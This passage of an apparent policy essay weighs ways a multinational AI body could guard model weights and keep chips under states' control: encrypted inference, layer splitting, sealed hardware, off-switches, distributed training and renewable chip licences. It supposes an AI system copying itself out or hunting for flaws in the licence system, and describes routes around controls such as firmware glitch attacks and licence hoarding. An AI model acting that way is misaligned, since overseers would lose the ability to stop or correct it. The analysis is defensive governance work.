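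Most of the speed records come from two-party systems. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, one for each party. They prepared much of the work in advance as single-use keys, which took up 83 gigabytes for a 16-token input. If each new token also needed 83 gigabytes of keys, a 1,000-token answer would need 83 terabytes.

Huang and colleagues treat long-distance networks as the realistic case, because parties that must not collude should not share a building or a cloud provider. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports that a pass through a LLaMA model takes more than ten times as long on a network with a 70-millisecond round trip and lower bandwidth as on a local network.

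#### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and obtain an encrypted result. The computer must use polynomials to approximate other functions. This method needs little communication but an enormous amount of calculation. Each operation also adds noise to the encrypted numbers, so the computer must regularly refresh them through a computation-heavy step called bootstrapping.

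Almost all the current work is meant to hide a user's question from the company running the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights readable on the server, which a joint AI body would need to avoid. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that the server can hold encrypted weights instead, but that this affects the speed. With encrypted weights, every result after the first layer is encrypted too, so the computer then has to multiply two encrypted numbers at each step, which takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

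The output would also be encrypted, so the states would have to help decrypt every answer. They would need proof that they were decrypting an answer and not a piece of the weights, because the two look alike when encrypted.

Progress is quick. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on the same type of chip with a model of the same size. Producing text takes longer than reading a prompt because the model must run again for every token. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a seven-billion-parameter model. In most systems, the user's computer decrypts each token and sends it back in encrypted form. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) avoids these exchanges by keeping the whole process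 encrypted on the server, but even GPT-2 small, a tiny model, then needs about nine minutes per token.

| Method and source | Model | Machines and network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | One B200, 64 requests at once | 0.0055 seconds per token |
| Multi-party, Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | Two GPUs side by side | 6.2 seconds per pass (16 tokens), 10.6 seconds (64 tokens) |
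| Multi-party, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* | LLaMA | Local network, or 70 milliseconds there and back | 18 seconds or 193 seconds per pass |
| Homomorphic, You and colleagues | Llama-3, 8 billion | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds for a 128-token prompt |
| Homomorphic, Park and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 seconds per token |
| Homomorphic, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | GPT-2 small, 124 million | One H100 | 544 seconds per token |

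Each pass yields one new token, so multi-party computation on neighbouring machines is about a thousand times slower than ordinary inference, and homomorphic encryption about six thousand times slower, although the hardware differs. These figures understate the slowdown for both methods, because Ma and colleagues normally treat the weights as public and the homomorphic systems are built to hide the prompt. The ordinary chip was also serving 64 requests at once at that speed.

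The models are also small. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 20 systems that have run language models under homomorphic encryption, and none of those models has more than eight billion parameters. A frontier model may be a hundred times larger. Huang and colleagues expect chips to improve faster than networks, which would favour homomorphic encryption in the long run, but chips designed for it are not yet on sale.

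The remaining leak is small if the mathematics holds. However, enough colluding parties can still recover the weights, either by combining their shares in multi-party computation or by jointly decrypting the weights in the homomorphic version.

### Giving each state some of the layers

The states could also divide the model itself. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. Nine states could each host a ninth of the stack, so that no data centre holds the whole model.

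The drawback is delay. Suppose a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel from one site to the next. Each token has to pass through all nine sites and return to the first before work on the next can begin, which takes at least 9 × 30 = 270 milliseconds. That is about 3.7 tokens per second, roughly fifty times slower than the ordinary inference in the table. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take four and a half minutes, and an AI agent that needed 100,000 tokens for a task would take seven and a half hours instead of nine minutes. Better equipment would not help much, since light in an optical fibre covers only about 6,000 kilometres in 30 milliseconds.

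Serving many users at once makes up for the lost output. If each site needs 5 milliseconds to process a batch of requests, a full circuit takes 9 × 35 = 315 milliseconds, and a single batch would leave each site idle for 310 of them. With 63 batches in circulation, every site is always busy and one batch completes its circuit every 5 milliseconds, the same rate as if the sites were next door to each other. But each user gets only about three tokens per second. The sites also have to keep seven times as many conversations in memory, because nine batches would be enough to keep them busy without the distance.

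A small helper model could shorten the wait by predicting several tokens ahead, which the large model would then check in one pass. Even so, this arrangement suits large volumes of routine work better than a long chain of reasoning that someone needs today.

#### What the states could still piece together

Each state can read its own layers, and the states holding the adjacent layers can see everything that goes into and comes out of that state's layers. These inputs and outputs are the data they would need to train a substitute, and experiments by Martic and colleagues suggest that this could take much less training than starting from scratch.

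Splitting by layers also gives every state a veto, because the model can't run with a ninth of it missing. For a six-of-nine rule, the founders could copy Shamir's padlocks by cutting the model into 126 blocks and giving each block to four states. Any six states would then have all the blocks, and any five would lack exactly one. But each state would hold 56 blocks, or 44% of the model, and five colluding states would need to retrain only one block in 126, a weakness that a split key doesn't have.

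Spies could also collect the layers one site at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prevent this by regularly changing the weights on both sides of each boundary in ways that cancel out. In the simplest case, one site multiplies by 3 and the next by 4, which makes 12. If the first site doubles its weight and the second halves its own, they have 6 and 2, which still make 12. Another change, by a factor of five, gives 30 and 0.4. A thief who took the 6 earlier and the 0.4 later would get 2.4 instead of 12, which is useless. In real models, the changes use large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the sites delete each matrix after using it.

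Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to the delay and 10% to the memory needed. Ten thousand changes left the model's performance intact. When Long and colleagues combined layers from different times, repairing the model took at least 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch.

They tested the method only in simulations on a single machine, with models of up to about a billion parameters. It assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the sites. For nine states, it would serve much the same purpose as refreshing the shares of a key, stopping slow theft but not a group of states that all copied their layers on the same day. Long and colleagues add that weights nobody can assemble also can't be inspected for safety, which would be a serious drawback for a body that is supposed to test its models carefully.

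### Keeping custody of the weights during training

Training is harder to protect than inference. The weights change at every step, so there is no finished file to lock until training ends, and by then the people running it may have kept their own copies.

Sealed hardware could keep the weights unreadable from the start. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% when training models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200 chips, and 24% with a less precise number format that normally saves time. On the $6.6 billion training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, a 10–13% slowdown would cost roughly $700–900 million. The cost could be higher, because frontier training needs constant traffic between servers and sealed mode blocks the fastest route.

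The servers would also have to encrypt every checkpoint, the saved copy from which training resumes after a failure, before it left the sealed area. Encryption needs only the states' joint public key, so no state has to be present. Restoring a checkpoint takes six states, and machines in a large cluster fail often, so waiting for the states each time would leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. The surviving servers could instead keep the current key in memory and pass it to a replacement once it proves that it runs the same software. The body would then need the states only after the whole cluster shut down.

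The engineers are the hardest problem. An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Engineers change the training code repeatedly, and one extra line could write the weights to a disk in readable form. The states would have to review each version before approving its fingerprint, which would slow the work and require experts as good as the body's own. Sealed mode also switches off the chips' detailed profiling tools, which could leak protected data, so the engineers would find it harder to see why a run was slow.

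Dalrymple would build part of the review into the chips. His version of model locking would release the weights from a large training run only after the model passed a set of tests, which could include attacks by another AI system.

Cryptographic training is out of reach. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that one step of prompt tuning, a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of numbers added to the input, took 7,287 seconds (about two hours) under multi-party computation on a long-distance network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take 23 years. A new method cut the time per step to 211 seconds, but prompt tuning is a tiny task compared with training a whole model.

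Splitting the layers among states works better for training than for inference, because training processes huge batches and no user is waiting for each word. A training step would need eight hops forward and eight back, which would take about half a second in total, and a step on a large model can already take many seconds. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle. If a batch had 10 million tokens and each carried 10,000 two-byte numbers, 200 gigabytes would cross every border in each direction. Even a line carrying one terabit per second would need 1.6 seconds to send that much data. Long and colleagues found that changing the weights at the boundaries added only 1.6% to training time, again on small models.

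### What could run a frontier model today

Sealed hardware is the only arrangement for protecting a running model that is close to usable at frontier scale. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion parameters on eight sealed chips and lost between 2% and 11% of performance, depending on input length. The founders could buy the same equipment now. Training on sealed hardware looks possible, but nobody has published measurements for a frontier-scale cluster.

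Sealed hardware would best protect the weights from a director or an engineer who can give orders to the servers but can't take one apart unnoticed. It would protect them much less from a host state, which could bring a laboratory into the building and work on the servers for as long as it needed. The founders could make that harder by spreading the model's layers over sealed servers in several countries, so that breaking the seal at one site would yield only part of the model, but the model would then answer slowly. Without this split, the safety of the weights would depend on inspectors in the server halls and on the honesty of two American chip companies.

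## Data centres in several countries, each with an off-switch

Sealed hardware does little to stop soldiers who occupy a data centre from using the model. A cruder remedy is for the host state to turn the machines off. In MacAskill's plan, which puts half the compute in the United States, the leverage this gives each founder would depend on its share of the chips and on whether the body could carry on without them.

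### What a host state can withhold

The most obvious off-switch is the electricity supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a shutdown must include the backup supply, and that outsiders can check it by measuring how much power the site draws. If a state controls only the public grid, a site with its own generators may keep running, so police would have to go in. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include off-switches. They consider a complete shutdown reliable even if monitoring fails, because whoever runs a building can cut the power to every chip in it from a single point. If the building also houses computers that a hospital or bank needs, staff can unplug just the AI servers, but it is simpler to keep the body's chips in separate buildings.

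A state can also cut the data centre's network links. The chips keep working, but they can't serve users elsewhere, take part in a training run with other sites or send the weights abroad. Cutting the links is a sensible first move against an AI system that may be trying to copy itself, though people inside the building could still use the model.

Keeping the staff out works more slowly. If each chip breaks down or stalls once a year, a site with 62,500 chips has a fault about every eight minutes. A restart fixes many of these faults, but the rest pile up until a technician can get in. Confiscating the chips takes longer still, although the state can then use them itself.

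A state needs only officials and police on its own soil to do all of this. A remote command can reach across borders, but it works only if the equipment at the other end carries it out. MacAskill's plan needs remote commands because its off-switches are meant to restrain the United States, where the other founders have no police. American soldiers who held a data centre could cut the line that carries the signal or bypass the breaker it controls. One answer is to build the off-switch into the chips, so that they stop when a signal fails to arrive.

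In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technological hurdle to data-centre-level controls. They gave their lowest readiness rating to controls built into chips or software, and warned that software controls may be easier to subvert than the alternatives.

### Pausing, erasing or destroying

Cutting the power is reversible. A state could also erase the keys that the chips use to read the weights, or destroy the chips. The table gives rough estimates for a state that hosts 6.25% of the body's compute. They are based on a five-year chip life and a total cost of $20.6 billion for all the body's chips, which Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster in 2028.

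| Action | Speed | Cost of a false alarm | Dependence on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power by hand | Minutes, once officials are inside | $700,000 for each idle day, plus any unsaved work | None, if the breaker is manual |
| Erasing keys by remote command | Seconds | The same, until the states supply the key again | High: the network and the chips must obey |
| Destroying the chips | Minutes with a built-in device, far longer by hand | $1.3 billion | None by hand; otherwise the device's trigger |

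A day-long false alarm costs about 1,800 times as much if the state destroys the chips as if it only cuts the power. States would therefore be much more willing to cut the power than to destroy the chips when the evidence is weak, as it may well be in a real emergency.

On the sealed servers described earlier, a power cut also erases the key, so a single host can force the body to ask its members for permission. If the alarm was false, the delay does little harm. A remote command to erase the key would be faster, but it might have to pass through systems that the body's staff or AI maintain. Erasing the key also leaves the chips usable by anyone who has a readable copy of the weights.

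Destruction is the only one of these steps that an occupier can't undo. It suits Finnveden's variant, in which each founder can destroy its own GPUs. But a device that can destroy the chips in minutes is also a target, since a hacker who reached its trigger could destroy them.

### How much each founder could take away

MacAskill doesn't say how the eight smaller founders would divide their half of the compute. If they divided it equally, each would host 6.25% of the total. The table shows how long a job that takes 100 days on all the chips would take after a shutdown, assuming the body can move work freely between sites.

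| Who switches off | Compute left | Length of a 100-day job |
|---|---|---|
| One small founder | 93.75% | 107 days |
| Four small founders | 75% | 133 days |
| All eight small founders | 50% | 200 days |
| The United States alone | 50% | 200 days |
| The United States and four others | 25% | 400 days |

A small founder that switched off alone would delay the job by a week, and would be left with an idle data centre and angry partners. All eight small founders would have to switch off together to match what the United States can do alone. The body could also replace the lost computing power if it kept getting new chips. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years. If the body's own stock grew that fast and the new chips went to other countries, it would make up for the loss of one small founder in about three weeks, and of all eight in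 about seven months.

The shares might not be equal, either. The draft treaty in Forethought's version of the proposal puts the second half of the compute "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries". All of it could go to Canada, for example. Canada would then have as much leverage as the United States, and the other seven founding members would have no data centres to switch off.

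Switches that work only on a state's own territory are weak against the danger MacAskill has in mind. If the United States seized the project, the other founders could shut down all their own sites, but the Americans would still have half the chips. The same is true if the body's director defies the members with US support. The switches are much stronger against a director or an AI system that no government supports, because the nine hosts together can shut down everything. But all nine have to act, since a single small host that sided with the body would keep 6.25% of the compute running.

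### Why the model would keep running

That 6.25% matters because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If the body had a million B200 chips, a small founder with that share would host 62,500 of them. At eight chips per copy, it could run about 7,800 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each working on many tasks at once. The American half, with 500,000 chips, could run 62,500 copies.

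The body would also choose which work to drop. After losing half its chips, it could turn away paying customers and keep running the copies of the model that do AI research or look for weaknesses in the members' security. The members might then see their service decline sharply while the work that worried them continued as before.

A partial shutdown can therefore put pressure on a leadership that wants its next model soon, but much less on a leadership, or an AI system, that can get what it wants with the current one. Barnett and colleagues similarly distinguish between restricting training and restricting inference. They argue that if dangerous systems already exist, governments have to concentrate on inference, and controls on training matter less.

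### Training across distant sites

Until recently, one state could have expected to interrupt a training run by switching off its chips. In the usual method, many groups of chips each hold the same version of the model and work on different data. After every step they exchange corrections and apply the same update, and no group can continue until all have finished. *Agora* (2026) says this requires very fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. If a state withdraws its chips, the others have to wait until the system regroups without them. Newer "elastic" software handles the regrouping automatically.

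Nine countries could hardly train a large model together this way, because their data centres would spend too much time waiting for each other. MacAskill's dispersal depends on a looser method, and the most thoroughly tested one comes from Google. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

1. Each "learner", which could be a whole data centre, has its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data without waiting for the others.
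2. The system treats the model as 24 fragments. At each step the learner sends one of them to a central synchroniser, so every fragment takes its turn once in 24 steps.
3. The synchroniser merges the versions it has received and sends back the result. It waits briefly for latecomers, but a single learner is enough for it to continue.
4. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current state from another learner and rejoins.

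Douillard and colleagues tested this by simulating constant breakdowns in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard elastic training. The resulting five-billion-parameter models did about equally well on text and image tests. A separate announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. A simulation with eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

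This makes dispersal practical, but it also removes much of the leverage that dispersal was supposed to create. Suppose the body's compute formed 16 equal learners, eight of them in the United States and one in each of the other founding countries. In Google's simulation with 16 learners and 1.2 million chips, ordinary breakdowns used up 7% of the chips' time. A small founder that switched off its learner would remove 6.25% of the body's compute, about as much as was lost to breakdowns in the simulation.

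Slowing the network links would not achieve much more. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, describes a method in which each site exchanges updates directly with a few others at a time. The method kept most of its training speed during temporary cuts in bandwidth, even severe ones. It also needs no central synchroniser, which in Google's design would be the obvious thing for a host state to seize. But that synchroniser runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power than a learner, so the body could probably replace it in another country.

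New sites can also join during a run. Douillard and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with four learners and raised the number to 16 for part of the run. Training finished in 62% of the usual time, with no clear loss of quality. A body that lost one data centre could bring in another without restarting the run.

Google compared the quality of the two methods only on models with up to nine billion parameters, far below frontier scale. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports success with another method, but only on models of seven and nine billion parameters. Douillard and colleagues found that their method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew, which suggests that size won't be the main obstacle. The simulated breakdowns were also random and temporary. A run that permanently lost half its learners would take about twice as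 long, and nobody has published a test of how the loss would affect the model.

The founders could insist on the rigid method, so that any withdrawal would interrupt training. That would be expensive, because every hardware fault would interrupt it too. The body's engineers could also change the software later. Google's method gives each learner a complete copy of the model, so each host state would have a copy in a building it could seize, and only sealed hardware would stop that state from reading the weights.

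### A few remote sites that many states can shut down

The opposite approach is to put most of the compute in a few places and give many states the means to stop it. Its forerunner is *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that states would sabotage any rival about to gain control of the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the predicted sabotage ranges from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and their energy supply. To make such a standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities and giving the rivals joint control of off-switches. These switches would restrain competing national projects, and the plan doesn't include a joint body.

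A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence applies the idea to an international organisation. The organisation would keep most of the world's frontier compute in one or a few remote, closely monitored sites, and would punish rule-breaking states by cutting their access to its models and chips. Members would have their own remote off-switches for the sites, which about 30% of them could trigger together. That figure is an illustration, and the final threshold might be above 50%. A low threshold prevents a majority from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to act, but still doesn't let a single state stop everything. If the off-switches failed, perhaps because someone had captured the organisation, any state with suitable weapons could attack the sites without a vote or any equipment that the organisation controlled.

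If each of the nine founders had one vote, three states would be enough to reach the 30% needed to trigger the off-switches. If votes followed MacAskill's equity shares, the United States could trigger them alone, but the other eight could not, because together they hold only 15% of the equity. A rule like this restrains the largest member only if each state has one vote.

Concentrating the compute at a single site solves the main problem with partial shutdowns, because a successful command would stop nearly all the training and running copies at once. This makes it easier to stop a body, or an AI system, that no host supports. Inspectors would also have fewer buildings to watch. But the host country has physical control of the site. If it seized the site and disabled the remote switches, it would have all the compute. Dispersal limits the damage from a disloyal host, since under MacAskill's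 plan the United States would have only half.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, tries to avoid the problem of the disloyal host by placing each country's data centres abroad, within reach of its rival. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the cheating side's data centres. Forethought worries that detection could take days. In that time, the cheating side might copy out its weights, disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

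A third power makes this harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach, and China might be working with Europe. A joint body with nine founders would face many more combinations of this kind.

### Force as a last resort

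The multi-sovereign proposal keeps force in reserve because a missile strike does not depend on the body's software. It also describes milder steps to take first, from market restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage, so that both sides have chances to back down. Putting the data centres in remote places would keep casualties low. In defence of the idea, the proposal points out that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. That is some evidence that a limited strike need not lead to nuclear war, but those strikes took place in a war that had already begun, whereas a strike on a data centre could start one.

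Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat, whether or not AI could really give the United States the power they fear. China might see a joint body in which the United States had 52% of the votes as much the same threat. If the sites were designed to be easy to destroy, outsiders could destroy them too. The host would then want air defences, which the other members could take as a sign that it meant to keep the machines for itself.

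Escalating slowly is safer because months of sanctions and warnings give a government the chance to reconsider, but it may take too long. Forethought fears that a delay of a few days could be fatal once AI is improving very fast. A state that skipped the milder steps, however, would have to strike on early and uncertain evidence. Only some states could strike at all. New Zealand has no weapon that could reach a data centre in Texas, while the United States could hit a site in any of the other eight countries. Among MacAskill's founders, a strike would therefore be most useful to the United States, the member that the off-switches were supposed to restrain.

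## Chips that stop unless states renew their permission

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests that several parties could share a "start switch" for very large AI jobs. The chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it with its own cryptographic key. Nuclear weapons have similar locks, called permissive action links, which take more than one authorised person to open.

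Sastry and colleagues called the idea "highly speculative" and thought it might be justified only in extreme scenarios. Sharing control of the chips would stop any one party from acting recklessly, but it would also give every party a veto over useful work. The parties approving a job would have to know enough about it to judge it, although the details might be commercial or military secrets.

For a joint AI body, a start switch's bigger weakness is that it works only once, so it would not stop soldiers who seized a data centre in the middle of a job. An operating licence avoids this because the approval expires.

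### From one licence to the next

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes the simplest version. It changes only the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The example in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip then goes through these steps:

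1. When it starts up or runs out of cycles, it looks in its memory for a new licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the authority's public key.
3. It records the serial number permanently, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the new cycles to its meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
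5. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it refuses all further work.

Petrie had a national export regulator in mind but notes that the chip could require signatures from several regulators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for this kind of check. The chip stores every state's public key and counts valid signatures, ignoring repeats, until it reaches the required number. Unlike threshold signing, this leaves a record of which states agreed.

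The chip can limit each licence by work done or by time. Counting cycles is easy, but idle chips use none of their allowance, so the body's staff could hoard unused licences. To prevent this, the states could demand proof that the chips had used up their old licences before the states issued new ones. A calendar expiry date would also prevent hoarding, but the chip would then need a clock that nobody could slow down or set back, and a battery to keep the clock running during a power cut.

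### Why the states need only do nothing

States can shut down chips that need renewed licences just by not signing new ones, whereas a stop command requires them to notice the problem, agree to act and get the command through. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes such licensing as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An occupier can block a stop command, but blocking a licence only makes the chip stop sooner.

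Chips that need regular licence renewals suit MacAskill's design much better than switches that depend on territory. New Zealand can't send police to a data centre in Texas, but it can refuse to sign a renewal. If American soldiers seized the half of the chips on American soil, those chips would stop when their licences ran out, unless enough other founders agreed to renew them.

The disadvantage is that a broken network link or a government in crisis could stop the body's work just as a deliberate refusal would. Longer licences make such accidents less likely to interrupt work, but they also delay a deliberate shutdown. The table shows this delay, assuming that the states stop signing at a random moment and all the licences expire together.

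| Licence length | Average delay | Longest delay | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 365 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 |
| 3 months | 45 days | 90 days | 4 |

An occupier who seized the chips just after a three-month renewal could complete most of a 100-day training job. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup if the network fails. In this later design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a host state could force the body to ask for permission by briefly cutting the electricity, as with sealed servers.

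### The flexHEG design

Firmware can be changed quickly but is hard to protect from someone with physical access to the chip. A common attack replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are meant to withstand tampering even by states. Dalrymple came up with the concept, and the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out an early version. The design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip.

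The guarantee processor is a small, general-purpose computer between the AI chip and everything outside it. It checks licences and can block the AI chip from working. Because it can read the data and instructions going in and out, it could also enforce more specific rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a single model. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck samples of the AI chip's work, which would take about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

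The processor is hardest to bypass if all traffic has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne think the card that connects a server to the network is the most promising part for outsiders to modify, because data-centre owners can already replace it, as Amazon does. The processor would encrypt the traffic, which they estimate would take the equivalent of 0.5% of an H100's computing power on the route to the wider network, 3% on the fast links between neighbouring chips, and 11% for all traffic between the chip and its memory.

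The battery-powered enclosure surrounds both processors with a fine conducting mesh and other sensors. If someone drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change and the enclosure erases the secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by sending a voltage surge through it, permanently altering thousands of tiny connections inside it, or igniting a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns extremely hot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This removes much of the risk of a hacker destroying the body's chips.

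Cooling and repairs make the enclosure hard to build. A B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving a gap for an attacker's probe. Technicians also can't open the enclosure to replace a broken part. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 chips, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A sealed enclosure with many chips would therefore need spares inside.

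The founders would have to be careful about what happens when the battery runs out. One option in the 2024 memo is a circuit that needs electricity to hold back the nanothermite, so that a loss of power sets it off. Cutting the electricity is otherwise the most reversible kind of shutdown, but with this circuit, a host state that cut it for long enough to drain the battery would permanently destroy the chips. It would be safer for a loss of power to erase the keys instead.

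### Rules that expire

A flexHEG device can also require its rules to be renewed. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each set of rules is a firmware update signed by the approvers, which are the states or blocs whose signatures the device requires before it accepts new rules. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and the device locks if nobody has installed a newer one by then. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly. If the approvers failed to agree on new rules, a smaller number of them could extend the current ones.

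If licences did not expire, a chip's owner could keep using old, looser rules after everyone else had accepted stricter ones. A licence can also help enforce firmware updates by specifying the oldest version on which it is valid.

The two kinds of permission differ in how much they let the states stop. One signed update works for every device, so letting it expire stops all of the body's chips. Licences can name individual chips, so the states could stop an occupied data centre in Virginia while the sites in Japan and Germany carried on. MacAskill leaves open whether his off-switches stop one site or all of them, and the choice between updates and licences would settle this.

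Dalrymple wants updates to be possible much more often, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. He also wants the current quorum of approvers to be able to sign an update that changes who must approve the next one. One state or a small group could then start the system and bring in others later without replacing any chips. MacAskill hopes that China will eventually join his project, and such an update could make China an approver on chips already running.

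The same feature could let a majority remove the minority's power for good. If an update needed only six states' approval and the United States won over five others, those six could rewrite the rules so that American approval alone was enough. Dalrymple would allow updates that permanently rule out certain future changes. The founders could use one to protect each state's vote, but they would have to do so before any dispute began.

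### What a locked chip may still do

When its permission expires, a chip could go back to a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. This is a fixed set of limited rules that Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. The rules might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, if its connection to other machines was too slow for it to join a larger one. They might also always allow certain approved jobs, such as running a model that has passed its safety tests.

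Fallback rules limit the harm that a government can do to ordinary users by withholding permission, but they could defeat the purpose of a joint AI body's licence. If the rules always allowed the body to run its approved models, the states could stop the next model but not the current ones. The founders would probably want the rules to allow only small jobs, or named services that hospitals and other users depend on.

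A simpler fallback is to slow the chips down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance. A body with a million such chips could still do as much work as one with 10,000 unrestricted chips, which might be enough computing power to search for a flaw in the licence system.

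Fallback rules are also hard to correct. They offer protection only if the states can't change them at any time, so a mistake stays in the chip until its owner agrees to fix it. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of flexHEG would probably have to omit fallback rules.

### Working without an outgoing link

Renewing a licence doesn't require an internet connection. Someone can bring the licence file on a storage device, or the states can broadcast it into the building through a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Dalrymple requires this because a dangerous AI system should not gain a route to the outside world through the equipment meant to contain it. It also assures the owner that the states can't use the licence system to spy on the work.

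A one-way link into the building rules out some protections. In Petrie's later design, the chip creates a random number called a nonce, and a licence is valid only for that number, so no one can use it twice. The number has to leave the building before the states can sign it. Petrie also describes a version in which the nonce is a fixed identity number plus a count of past licences. The states could work out the next value, so nothing would have to leave. The chip would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory to record daily licences for five years.

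With no outgoing link, the states also receive no report of what the chips are doing, so they would have to base each renewal on what inspectors saw inside the building.

### Parts built by rival blocs

All of this fails if the country that makes the guarantee processor has hidden a flaw in it. As described earlier for sealed hardware, Aarne and Petrie propose that two blocs each build a processor and that the device lock if the two outputs differ. A licence would then have to satisfy both processors, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to bypass the other.

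Someone could tamper with the part that makes the comparison, so the blocs would have to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. An attacker would then have to get through both, including the one its own side had not designed. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

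The blocs could safely build each other's enclosures, but not each other's processors. If one bloc built all the processors for the other's chips, it could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to shut those chips down. Duplicate processors have a milder form of the same problem, because any mismatch locks the device and a bloc could therefore stop every chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne mention a version with three processors in which two can outvote the third, which would prevent a single bloc from doing this.

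Nobody has worked out what duplication would cost. Aarne and Petrie mention a rise from 5% to 10%, but only as an illustration. Abecassis and colleagues project a $20.6 billion cluster for 2028, and an extra five percentage points of that would be about $1 billion. This is small compared with the harm of losing control of the project.

Even if a chip's design is trustworthy, the factory could produce chips that differ from it. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and taking some apart to compare them with the plans. If someone had added 1,000 altered devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%. If there were only eight, enough to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model, the chance would be 0.8%. Sampling therefore protects against a large secret supply of chips that ignore licences, but not against one altered server.

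### Off-switches spread through the chip

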